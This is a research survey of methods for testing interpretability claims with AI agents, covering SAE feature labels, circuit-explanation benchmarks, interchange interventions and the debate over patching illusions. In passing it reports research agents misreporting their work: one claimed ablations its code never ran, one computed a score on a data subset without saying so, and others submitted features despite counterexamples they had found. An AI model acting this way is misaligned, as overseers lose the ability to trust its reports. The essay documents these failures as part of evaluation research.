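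Researchers tested explanations of neurons and features before they had agents to do it. In 2023, a team at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Jing Huang and colleagues tested these explanations in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), treating each as a claim that the neuron activates on all texts that fit the explanation and no others. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and interventions on the neurons gave little or no evidence that the model used them for the stated concepts. MAIA (2024), an agent for vision models by Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues, generates and edits images to see what changes a neuron's activation. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025), Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi looked for sentences that closely resemble those that activate a feature but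 should not activate it themselves, because such sentences better expose explanations that are too broad.

### Features that seemed to detect reasoning

Several research groups have looked for features behind the step-by-step reasoning that language models write out before they answer. They compared feature activations on reasoning text and other text, and called the features with large differences "reasoning features". But words like "wait" and "let me" are more common in reasoning text, so a feature that detects only these words would show the same difference.

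Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tried to tell the two apart. By their definition, a genuine reasoning feature fires reliably on reasoning and stays quiet on other text that borrows its phrases. It also keeps firing when someone rewords the reasoning without changing the logic. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Take 1,000 passages of written-out reasoning and 1,000 passages of general text, each up to 64 tokens long. Keep the 100 features whose peak activations differ most between the two sets, measured by Cohen's d (the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation).
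2. Insert a few of a feature's favourite tokens or short phrases into general text. If this raises its average activation by at least 0.2 standard deviations, count the feature as at least weakly token-driven.
3. Show a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest tokens and passages for a feature that got through step 2, and ask what pattern the feature detects.
4. Have Gemini write five non-reasoning texts that contain this pattern, and five paraphrases of reasoning passages that keep the meaning but change the wording.
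5. Run all ten texts. A false positive counts if its activation is more than half the feature's maximum on the original reasoning passages. A false negative counts if its activation is below 5% of that maximum.
6. Repeat until there are at least three of each, or for ten rounds. Gemini then decides whether the feature is genuine.

The main experiments covered 14 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, using two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and a Llama model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Depending on the combination, step 2 classed between 45% and 90% of the candidates as at least weakly token-driven. That is a low threshold, and the share with a large effect (at least 0.8 standard deviations) was between 23% and 66%.

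Ma and colleagues then ran the search on up to 20 of the remaining features from each combination, 248 in total, and none survived. Gemini attributed all of them to wording or style, 236 with high confidence. None of the 117 features tested from three other models survived either.

For example, feature 4010 of the smaller Gemma 3 fired on passages that work through simple arithmetic, including one about how many stamps a girl called Lily has left. Gemini guessed that the feature detects the phrase "First, I need to". Gemini wrote a text that begins "First, I need to wipe the table" and goes on about crumbs and paper towels, and the feature fired about as strongly as it had on the arithmetic. When Gemini reworded the stamp problem but kept the same subtraction ("She lost 1 stamp so subtraction is the right step"), the feature did not fire.

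These texts are good evidence against the label "reasoning", but Gemini's replacement label is also a hypothesis, and part of it must be wrong. Under that label, the feature fires on the word "I" in the phrase "First, I need to". Gemma processes text from left to right, so the activation at "I" cannot depend on the later words "need to". A text that begins "First, I forgot my keys" must produce the same activation at "I" as the text about the table.

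### How much the result depends on the search

The rules of the search made it hard for a feature to pass. Gemini could write up to 50 texts of each kind and needed only three successes with each. Even if a feature responded correctly to 90% of the texts written to make it fail, and the texts were independent, the search would get three successes with each kind about 79% of the time.

But the features did much worse than that. Ma and colleagues give the number of rounds for 153 features, 75% of which failed within two. A feature that was right 90% of the time would fail that quickly in only about one in 200 searches.

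The texts themselves are a more serious reason for doubt. Gemini wrote them, evaluated the results and gave the final verdict, and Ma and colleagues report no human check. Some published examples are debatable. One text meant to contain no reasoning describes someone checking a car ("I need to figure out which tire looks low"), which is arguably a small piece of practical reasoning. One supposed paraphrase of a reasoning passage only states that surrounding information helps AI systems interpret ambiguous queries. It contains no deliberation, so even a genuine reasoning feature might not activate on it.

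The experiment also had no control feature whose label should pass, such as one uncontroversially labeled "French text". Without one, it is hard to know how often the procedure would reject a correct label.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) included a human check in their study of false negatives, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a feature, without any label, and asked for ten similar texts. Of 1,347 features in Gemma 2 2B with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts. Human raters, who did not know where each text came from, then judged 62 texts that had failed to activate their feature. They rated 79% of these indistinguishable from the activating passages, compared with 83% for real activating passages.

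Most features did well in this test, probably in part because GPT-4.1-mini could reuse wording the examples shared, whereas Gemini was told to change the wording. Leaving out the label also removes an ambiguity. When a text fits the label but the feature does not fire, the label may be too broad, or the SAE may have learned a feature that misses some examples of its concept.

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might pick up verbal cues instead of reasoning. They model an activation as

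h = a v₁ + b g,

where v₁ is the direction of a recurring cue such as "wait", and g is random variation over k − 1 other directions, which stands for the many ways to express the same reasoning. The SAE pays a penalty of λ for each unit of feature activation. If it has one feature for each direction, the best it can do is shrink every component by λ/2 and set the smaller ones to zero.

For example, let a = b = 1, k − 1 = 100 and λ/2 = 0.3. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.7. The other components have a typical size of only 0.1 each, so nearly all of them disappear. In general, the expected sum of squares that survives from the varied part is at most

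b² · 2φ(u)/u, with u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. Here u is 3, so less than 0.3% of the varied part survives.

The derivation assumes that reasoning is spread thinly across many directions, so it explains how SAEs could miss reasoning but doesn't show that they do. Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single features, which leaves open the possibility that a model represents reasoning across many features at once.

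### Using counterexamples to improve a label

An agent can also use the failures it finds to write a better label. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, a system that does this. For each hypothesis about a feature, InterpAgent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that should not, then runs them all through the model.

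InterpAgent then scores each hypothesis on seven metrics. Two of them, a p-value and Cohen's d, compare the activations on the two sets of texts. For four others, a language model scores the hypothesis, for example by using it to predict which texts activate the feature. The seventh measures how similar the hypothesis and the texts are in meaning. InterpAgent ranks the competing hypotheses on each metric, averages the ranks, and revises the hypotheses where they did worst.

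One feature of Gemma 2 2B was first labeled "Expressions related to knowledge and understanding", particularly about technology and troubleshooting. Texts written to fit this label activated the feature no more than the controls did. The best revision added that the texts are in informal French, and texts written to fit it activated the feature far more than the controls did (Cohen's d = 2.53).

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared the first label for each feature with the labels from up to four rounds of revision:

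| Model writing the labels | Features | First label ranked best | A refined label ranked best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

They conclude that refinement consistently beats the first label, but they count it as better if any of up to four refined labels comes first. If all five labels were equally good, one of the four refined labels would come first 80% of the time. Refined labels came first about that often for Gemini and Claude, and GPT-4o mini's first labels came first more often than chance would predict. The French example shows that refinement can help a great deal, but the table is weak evidence that it usually does.

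The scores are also noisy because there are so few test texts. Two of the refined labels for the French feature are nearly the same, both describing it as a detector of colloquial French in discussions of technology and troubleshooting. One had a Cohen's d of 2.24, while the other had −0.72, meaning the texts written to fit it activated the feature less than the controls did.

InterpAgent stops after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the best label and its rank have stopped changing and new controls reveal no counterexamples. The second rule makes the outcome depend on how thoroughly the agent searches. If a label fails on 5% of the controls that the agent might write, a batch of 12 will contain no failure 54% of the time. Larger batches would be affordable, since the whole process cost $0.006 per feature with GPT-4o mini. A report that an agent found no counterexamples should therefore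 include how many texts the agent tried and how it chose them.

### Keeping some test texts hidden from the agent

An agent that writes its own tests may choose ones that its hypothesis passes. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by scoring the agent's answer on texts kept hidden from it. The agent must find the feature that best represents a given concept, such as Portuguese text, among 131,072 SAE features at one layer of Gemma 2 9B. It can test candidates on any texts it likes. The hidden set contains eight texts that have the property, eight "hard negatives" that are easy to confuse with them, such as an English text about Portuguese, and four unrelated texts.

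Good hard negatives can reveal a mistake quickly. While looking for a feature for cats, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate that activated at 32.92 on a sentence about a cat asleep on a windowsill. The agent then tested the candidate on "Copycat killer", where it activated at 44.00, and "Catalytic converter", where it activated at 24.54. The agent rejected the candidate because it was detecting the letters "cat". The feature the agent chose instead activated at 30.96, 1.27 and 0 on the same three texts.

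The agents sometimes ran a good test, found a counterexample and submitted the feature anyway. When Claude Opus 5 looked for a Portuguese feature, it wrote the same passage in Portuguese, Spanish and English, and submitted a feature that activated at 4.50 on the English version and only 3.81 on the Portuguese one. GLM-5.2, looking for a feature for clinical symptoms, found that its candidate activated at 70.25 on a medical history without symptoms. It dismissed this as negligible and submitted the feature. Comparing the activations with a threshold set in advance, as Ma and colleagues did, would catch such errors.

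The hidden texts also revealed failures that the agents' own tests had missed. The Portuguese features that Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna submitted did not fire at all on a Portuguese passage about rain but did fire on an English warranty statement.

A fixed set of hidden texts can also miss counterexamples. For each concept, the benchmark has a reference feature that people selected in advance. The one for Portuguese scored perfectly on the hidden texts because every Portuguese text activated it more than any control did. But when GPT-5.6 Sol tried an English paragraph about the Portuguese language, the feature activated at 33.67, higher than on two Portuguese texts (20.96 and 26.81). Claude Opus 4.8 got an activation of 45.58 from a French passage about Brazil.

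Both agents submitted other features, which did not fire on these texts. The agents lost points mainly because their features fire more weakly on Portuguese. Kimi K3 submitted the reference feature and got the top score. Hidden texts are a useful check on an agent's own tests, but a new search can still find failures that the hidden texts don't reveal.

A feature can fire on the right texts and still matter little to what the model does, like the sentiment neuron that Leavitt and Morcos described. A search that only writes texts and reads activations would miss this. To measure the effect, Tan and colleagues added each feature's direction to the residual stream while the model was writing, and scored how much more of the concept appeared in its answers. The best agent scored 92.91 out of 100 for telling the right texts from the controls, close to the reference features' 98.92. The best score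 for influencing the model's answers was 31.47, compared with 57.75 for the reference features. Several of the submitted Portuguese features produced no Portuguese on six test prompts.

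## AI agents that test claims about circuits by intervention

To test a claim about what a component does, an agent has to change the component's activation and see how the output responds. This takes more steps than writing a text and reading the activation it produces. The agent must work out what the claim predicts, choose an intervention that could show the prediction is false, write and run the code, and decide whether the result fits the prediction. A mistake at any step can produce a false counterexample or make the agent miss a real one.

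*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) measured several of these steps separately in a system called HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain). HyVE receives an already located circuit and explains its components one at a time. It writes the hypotheses it tests, whereas in the proposal a person would write them. Its results show how well an agent can test a claim about a component, but they are only indirect evidence about the proposal because they don't show how well an agent can challenge a claim that someone else believes.

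### A test of one component

One of the models that HyVE examined is a small transformer that reads a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the sequence c, x, a, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3. The circuit has two components. An MLP in the first layer marks every "x", and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks. HyVE did not know this, and had only the names of the two components and some examples of inputs and outputs. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, it dealt with the MLP in five steps:

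1. Observe. HyVE compared the MLP's outputs for different letters. The output for "x" was at a distance of about 2.65 from the others, which were only 0.04 to 0.07 apart.
2. State a hypothesis. The MLP detects whether a letter is "x" and sends the same signal at every position.
3. Derive a prediction. If the MLP's output at an "x" comes from a different letter instead, the model should act as if the "x" were not there. The reverse swap should make it act as if there were an extra "x".
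4. Intervene. HyVE wrote and ran code that made both swaps.
5. Decide. The effects were about 0.97 and 0.99, on a scale where 1 normally means that the output changed as much as if the letter itself had changed. HyVE accepted the hypothesis.

For c, x, a, the hypothesis predicts that the first swap changes the output to 0, 0, 0. The reverse swap, made at the "c", should change it to 1, 1, 2/3. Both swaps are interchange interventions.

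An agent trying to refute the hypothesis would also make swaps that should change nothing. For example, it could swap the outputs for "a" and "b", or copy the signal from an "x" at the first position to an "x" at the fifth. If the signal depended on position, the second swap could reveal it, while swaps at a single position might not.

HyVE described the attention head as averaging the marks but attending more to "x" than to other letters, when it actually attends to all the letters equally. One plan for testing the head was too weak to catch this error. The plan was to apply mean ablation and check whether the damage varied with the fraction of "x" so far, which could show that the head matters but not how it divides its attention. Simple arithmetic would have raised doubts about the description. In the sequence c, x, a, equal weights give the correct average of 1/3, but doubling the weight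 on "x" gives 2/4.

HyVE's instructions tell the agent to count an ambiguous result as a refutation. This is sensible when the agent wrote the hypothesis, because it can try again after a mistaken refutation, up to a limit of three hypotheses per component. If a person wrote the hypothesis, the same rule would make the agent report unclear results as counterexamples. An agent searching for counterexamples should therefore be able to answer "inconclusive".

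### Scores on models with known circuits

Grading an agent's explanations requires models whose circuits people already know. The Tracr compiler produces such models, but their weights look nothing like those of a trained network. InterpBench is a collection of transformers trained to imitate compiled models. The training rewards each transformer for matching its compiled counterpart when both undergo corresponding interchange interventions, and penalises contributions from components outside the circuit. The resulting models look more like ordinary networks, but researchers still know which component computes which step of the program. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes benchmarks with circuits known by construction as the clearest source of ground truth for locating circuits.

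Khan and colleagues built AgenticInterpBench by hand-labelling all 163 circuit components in 84 InterpBench models, using the source programs. The tasks include counting, sorting and matching, and the average circuit has only two components. They left out two IOI models because agents might remember the published circuit.

Each component has one of five tags. An indicator detects a property, a mapper transforms a single input, and a combiner merges several signals. An aggregator summarises several positions, and a router moves information between them. HyVE sees the list of tags only after it has finished testing, so the list cannot influence its hypotheses. Khan and colleagues ran the system with four language models:

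| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct descriptions of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Fit between hypothesis and observations (0 to 2) | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| Soundness of the test plan (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
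| Code that ran without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The tag accuracy overstates the agents' ability. Each of the benchmark's 120 MLPs is an indicator, a mapper or a combiner, and 72 are mappers. Each of its 43 attention heads is an aggregator or a router, and 32 are aggregators. Tagging every MLP as a mapper and every head as an aggregator would be right 64% of the time, without running the models. HyVE didn't know these frequencies, so it could not have deliberately exploited them, but the description scores are a better measure of what it understood.

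The three proprietary models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but their test plans were less reliable. For example, one agent studying a model that marks spam words claimed that an MLP combined information from earlier words. It planned to replace the MLP's activation at the spam words, ablate one neuron and look for a drop in performance. A drop would show that the MLP matters, but not that it uses earlier words. A direct test would change an earlier word and check whether the MLP's output at the later word changes.

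The ratings for hypotheses and test plans cover only 17 components. One of the paper's authors rated the hypotheses without a second rater. Two people rated the plans, but their agreement was only 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The differences between the models are therefore uncertain.

GPT-5.4 wrote the best test plans but the least reliable code. Many errors were ordinary programming mistakes, such as arrays of the wrong shape. Others came from forgetting the marker at the start of the text, which shifts every position by one. A crash makes the error obvious, but if the program keeps running, the agent intervenes on the wrong token and may report a false counterexample. Newer models probably make fewer coding errors.

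When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage and kept each initial hypothesis, tag accuracy fell by only 4 to 7 percentage points for the proprietary models and rose by 1 for Qwen. Since the agents' untested hypotheses earned most of the marks, the benchmark measures how well agents propose roles more than how well they refute them. Khan and colleagues don't report how often HyVE rejected false hypotheses or true ones, although the same models could be used to measure both.

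They also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without HyVE's fixed sequence of steps. It used the same language model and described the whole task correctly as often as HyVE did, 76.7% of the time. But it made a causal intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model under study. Because the answers alone don't show whether an agent intervened, people who want a hypothesis tested by intervention evidently need to require the intervention and check that it took place.

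Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle for circuits this small. HyVE cost $1.76 per circuit with Claude and $0.40 with Gemini.

### A backup head in Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a naturally trained model, Llama-3-8B, which adds three numbers in prompts of the form "A+B+C=". Earlier research had located a circuit for this task. Khan and colleagues chose ten components and worked out their roles by intervening on them in 99 prompts the model answered correctly. Five attention heads carry the numbers to the final position, two of them as backups.

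Four of the remaining components were included partly to mislead the agent. They look important under the logit lens, a method that converts an internal activation into scores for the next token, as if it were the model's final output. For the MLP in the last layer, the logit lens put the correct sum among the top five tokens on 57% of prompts, but ablating that MLP lowered the model's accuracy only from 100% to 99%.

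Three people rated the agents' descriptions:

| Language model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini's descriptions had been slightly better than the others' on the small models, but here it often took a logit-lens result as proof that a component caused the answer. Ten components are too few for a firm ranking, though the reversal is large enough to suggest that success on small constructed models may not carry over to real ones.

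The most relevant case for the proposal concerns a head in layer 16. Claude first hypothesised that this head was the main route for the third number, C, and predicted that ablating it would cause a large drop in accuracy. Accuracy did not drop, so HyVE recorded the hypothesis as refuted. Claude then proposed that the head was a backup that matters only when two heads in layer 15 are ablated. Ablating all three did cause a further drop. The researchers' own measurements also showed this, with accuracy at 41.4% without the two layer 15 heads and 12.1% without all three.

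Here the failure of a definite prediction led to a better hypothesis, much as it did when Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers. The case also shows why an agent should also test components in combination. Tested individually, the layer 16 head would have seemed irrelevant, and so would one of the two earlier heads, because removing it alone lowered accuracy by only 2 points. Barez and colleagues observe that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

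### Comparing agents with published explanations

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues used six circuits that people had already explained. Two were IOI circuits, in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The other four were for the greater-than task, predicting acronyms, naming the colour of an object, and remembering which object is in which box. The researchers gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of each circuit and 20 prompts, but not the published explanations.

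The agent could inspect attention, use the logit lens and replace activations with those from another prompt. Its instructions were to design experiments that "refine or falsify" its hypotheses, write new prompts and always include replacement experiments. It made 6,382 tool calls, or about 14 per component analysis.

Some of the prompts the agent invented are good ones to try when searching for counterexamples. It tried "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to" to test whether a head depended on the idea of giving, which all the IOI prompts share. It also wrote about a company sending a proposal to a client, to test whether the head depended on the prompt being about people.

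The agent concluded that one name-mover head works for the names of people but not for those of companies or celestial bodies. If this is right, the original IOI sentences could not have revealed this limit on the head's role, because all the names in them belong to people.

The same report also contains a doubtful conclusion that the head carries information about position, not about which name it is. The agent concluded this because replacing the head's activation did not transfer the other name to the output. Yet the logit lens showed the head strongly promoting the name it attended to, and Wang and colleagues had found that name movers copy names. The transfer probably failed because the other name movers, which the agent had left intact, kept supplying the original name.

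### The "previous-token head"

The agent's evidence also cast doubt on how Tigges, Hanna and colleagues had labeled head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M. In 2024, they described it as a previous-token head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one and copies information from it. In the IOI circuit, this head supposedly copies information about the first "John" to the next position, which helps later heads notice when "John" appears again.

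Haklay's agent did not know about this label, and its experiments did not consistently show the head attending to the previous token. The researchers then checked the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of texts, and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. The margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so the true figure is probably no more than half.

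This refutes the claim that the head nearly always attends to the previous token in ordinary text. But 42% is far more than chance, since a token in a long text has many earlier tokens to attend to. The head might also still behave on IOI sentences as Tigges and colleagues described, since those sentences make up a tiny part of ordinary text. People could accept the 42% and still disagree about whether it refutes the label "previous-token head", because the label has no stated scope or tolerance.

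Roughly as in the proposal, people had supplied the label, an agent produced evidence against it, and people made the decisive measurement. Unlike in the proposal, the agent was describing the head from scratch rather than trying to refute the label, and the researchers noticed that its description disagreed with the label. An agent that knew the label could have started with the 150 examples and looked for what the failures had in common.

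Haklay and colleagues found a similar problem in the circuit for remembering objects in boxes. Its discoverers had labelled 40 heads in LLaMA-7B as value fetchers, which should attend to the correct object and copy it to the output. On 500 examples, only 12 of the 40 heads gave the correct object the most attention at least half the time. One head did so in 2% of cases. For another, a wrong object from the prompt had the highest logit lens score 66% of the time.

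A causal test gave the label more support. The researchers replaced each head's activation with one from another prompt and counted how often the correct object became noticeably more probable, which would suggest that the head had been lowering its probability. This happened in at most 18% of cases for any head. However, a head with no effect would also do well on this test. The label may be right for the group as a whole but wrong for many of its members, and a precise hypothesis would need to specify whether it applies to the group or to each head.

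### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also devised a test for the claim that two heads do the same job. An attention head has one set of weights that determines where it attends (KQ) and another that determines what it copies (OV). If two heads really do the same job, giving one head the other's weights should barely change the model's output. The researchers made the two kinds of swap separately and defined the distance between heads h₁ and h₂ as

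dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV),

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much a swap changes the model's probabilities for the next token.

They then scored groups of heads by whether each head was closer to its own group than to the others. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a score near 0 means the groups overlap. On five of the circuits, random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the published groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07.

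The published groups are clearly better than random but not well separated. Poor separation doesn't refute them, because weights that work in one layer may fail in another even when both heads do the same job. The test is still useful to a searching agent because it gives a prediction to check for any claim that two heads are interchangeable, without anyone having to judge whether two verbal descriptions match.

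### How much the agents already knew

Like GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 had memorised the IOI circuit, so it could have explained the heads without learning anything from its experiments. When Haklay and colleagues asked it directly, it listed the heads by layer and number and described their roles. During the analysis, it never mentioned recognising the task, and its explanations were imperfect and mostly did not use the published terms. The researchers might have missed the problem if they had not asked.

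Informed guessing is harder to detect. Claude said it did not know the circuit for objects in boxes and could not name its heads, but it still guessed an algorithm broadly like the published one. The knowledge behind that guess may also explain why the agent scored no better overall than a version of Claude that received a fixed set of experimental results and had to explain each component in one pass. Freedom to design experiments helps an agent little when the right answer is easy to guess, but it matters more for finding a counterexample, which by definition contradicts what someone expected.

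To find out whether the agent used its experimental results on the IOI task, the researchers corrupted them. Each tool returned

(1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result,

with α between 0 and 1. Performance hardly changed at the lower noise levels but fell substantially when α rose above 0.7. If Claude had been relying only on memory, the noise should have made no difference, so the results must have mattered.

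The good performance at lower noise levels is harder to interpret, because the real pattern can survive a lot of noise. Suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9. With α at 0.7, "Mary" still has a probability of about 0.27, while the scrambling gives 0.63 to an arbitrary token. Over ten prompts, the arbitrary tokens will vary but the correct name will keep appearing, so a careful reader could work out what the head does. The experiment cannot distinguish this kind of inference from memory.

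Memorization is less of a problem for a counterexample itself, because anyone can check it whatever its source. But if an agent only recalled a published weakness, its success would be weak evidence of how well it would do with a new hypothesis.

### Giving agents a claim to test

One experiment in *Mechanist* comes closer to the proposal. The researchers gave agents only the central claim of each of 16 recent interpretability papers, without access to the paper or its code. The agents had to design and run their own tests, which three human experts graded. Mechanist, the system that the paper introduces, scored 83.3% for experimental design and 92.2% for execution, and it did better than Claude Code in all four graded areas.

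Some of the difference came from details that matter when testing someone else's claim. One claim called for steering a model by changing its activations in a particular way. Mechanist used that method, while Claude Code substituted another. If a substituted method fails, the failure may not be evidence against the original claim. The graders also penalised agents for using less data than they were supposed to without disclosing it. *The Story is Not the Science* describes a case of this, in which an agent computed a score on only the first 20 examples and did not mention it in its report.

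These grades measure how reliably the agents reproduced published claims. They do not show whether the agents would have noticed a false claim, because the researchers included none they knew to be false. An agent that designed reasonable experiments and always confirmed the claim could have scored well.

When Mechanist works on its own, a separate verification agent checks whether the results can be traced to completed experiments and whether they hold up with other methods, datasets or models. In one investigation, Mechanist studied how models keep facts apart from other people's beliefs. A prompt might include James's belief that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles (it is in New Jersey), followed by a question about either where the final is or where James thinks it is.

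In the small language model Pythia-1B, zeroing one head reduced accuracy on questions about a person's belief from 86% to 34%. Zeroing a different set of heads reduced accuracy on factual questions from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on belief questions to 100%. Zeroing random heads had little effect. Mechanist concluded that the model has separate heads for the two kinds of question.

That conclusion may be right, but a simpler explanation for the second result is that, without those heads, the model may repeat whichever place the prompt mentions. It would then get nearly every factual question wrong and every belief question right. An agent trying to refute Mechanist's account could add a sentence about someone else who thinks the final is in Dallas, then ask what James thinks. If the model still answered "Los Angeles" wherever in the prompt the new sentence appeared, that would be evidence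 against the simpler explanation. If it often answered "Dallas", the 100% accuracy on belief questions would no longer be good evidence that the model was keeping track of James's belief.

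## When a reported counterexample refutes the hypothesis

Repeating an agent's measurement shows only that the number is right. A reported failure refutes a hypothesis if four conditions hold:

1. The code did what the report claims.
2. The case lies within the hypothesis's scope.
3. The intervention left the model in a state it could plausibly reach, unless the hypothesis also covers other states.
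4. The disagreement exceeds the tolerance.

Agents sometimes violate the condition on code by misreporting what their code did. *MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025) describes research agents that claimed to have run ablations that their code did not run, and that claimed causal validation after checks that were not causal. Honest mistakes, such as the shifted token positions in HyVE's code, do the same harm.

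Checking whether a counterexample falls within the hypothesis's scope settles some cases quickly. Haklay's agent concluded that a name-mover head fails on company names. If so, this refutes the broad claim that the head moves any name, but not the IOI hypothesis, which covers only sentences about people.

For the greater-than circuit, whether a reported counterexample refutes the hypothesis depends on how far the hypothesis allows the circuit to differ from the model. In the ten worst freely mixed cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list, the KL divergence is above 5, but the circuit's top answer matches the model's. With matched inputs, the divergence never exceeded 0.60, but the top answers differed in six of the ten worst cases. After "The sanctions lasted from the year 1520 to 15", for example, the model's top answer is 30 and the circuit's is 21. A limit of 1 on the divergence would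 count only the freely mixed cases as failures, while a rule that the top answers must match would count only those six matched cases. Neither list contains a counterexample to the weaker claim that the circuit picks a later year.

### One corrupted input in the docstring task

Seven docstring failures share one corrupted input, and the circuit answered "file" in all of them, so they are closer to one observation than to seven. They don't show whether the problem is in the circuit or in the test.

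In the test, the circuit processed one function while the rest of the network processed another that strongly suggested "file". No ordinary input puts the model in that state, so one objection is that the test itself supplied the wrong answer. The seven cases still count against the strongest reading of the circuit, which implies that the rest of the network is irrelevant to the task. If it were irrelevant, its signal could not have changed the answer. The cases don't refute the weaker claim that the circuit finds the right parameter while the rest of the model processes a similar function.

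The matched inputs test this weaker claim. Their ten worst cases each have a different corrupted input, and the circuit gets all ten wrong. In six, it repeats a parameter the docstring has already described. So the circuit fails on some fair tests, and the shared input mainly explains why the failures in the other list are so similar. An agent could confirm this explanation by renaming "file" in the corrupted function and checking whether the circuit's answer changes too.

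### Interventions that create abnormal activations

The condition about plausible states has caused the longest dispute. It began when *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) examined patches that copy only one direction of an activation from another input. The paper's simplest example is a network that reads a number x, sets three hidden units (h₁, h₂, h₃) to (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The unit h₁ is disconnected from the output, and h₂ is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0.

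Suppose the network is processing x = 1 and the experimenter copies activations from its run on x = 5.

| What the experimenter copies | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The whole hidden state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Only h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Only the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Now suppose the hypothesis is that the input reaches the output only through h₃. If an agent makes the last patch, h₃ stays at 1 but the output jumps to 5, which looks like a counterexample. However, h₂ is 0 on every input, and the patch made it active by adding a difference taken from the disconnected unit. The hypothesis correctly describes every ordinary run, so the patch refutes it only if the hypothesis is also meant to cover states that no input produces.

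Makelov and colleagues worried about the opposite mistake, which is to conclude that a direction carries the information because such a patch works. They searched GPT-2 small for the signal to the name movers that encodes whether the right name comes first or second in the sentence. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until copying it produces the desired output. They then measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A reduction of more than 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

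| Place in the model | Whole activation | Learned direction | Learned direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, copying only the component along the learned direction works, even though copying the whole activation does not. The direction also loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed. Makelov and colleagues called this an illusion. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They accepted the direction in the residual stream as faithful because it hardly depends on a disconnected part.

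Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think these patches reveal facts about how networks spread information over many units, and that "illusion" is the wrong word. The small network can be read as computing x − x + x through three channels, two of which normally cancel. Copying the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 4, copying (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4, and copying h₃ raises it by 4. Makelov and colleagues agree that the choice between the two readings is arbitrary in the small network. But they find cancelling channels implausible in real models, because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would need to contain a pair of them.

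Wu and colleagues also argued that the test for illusions rejects h₃, the direction that everyone accepts. They calculated that a patch along h₃ gives 1.8 instead of 5 once its disconnected part is removed, but they didn't restore the remaining part to full length. Makelov and colleagues do restore it, which brings the output back to 5, so h₃ passes, but so does the illusory direction. Without that step, the illusory direction gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than h₃'s 1.8. The test fails to single out h₃ in this network either way, though this is weak evidence about the large gap between the MLP and the residual stream in GPT-2.

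The objection to the evidence from GPT-2 is stronger. The MLP patch changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues regard as a null result. Makelov and colleagues respond that several components usually contribute to the same task, so it is significant that patching one removes almost half of the logit difference. A drop of that size cuts typical odds of 33 to 1 in favour of the right name to about 6 to 1. The effect is real, but it is weak evidence of what the MLP represents. In another experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues reasonably doubt that such directions would work for other facts.

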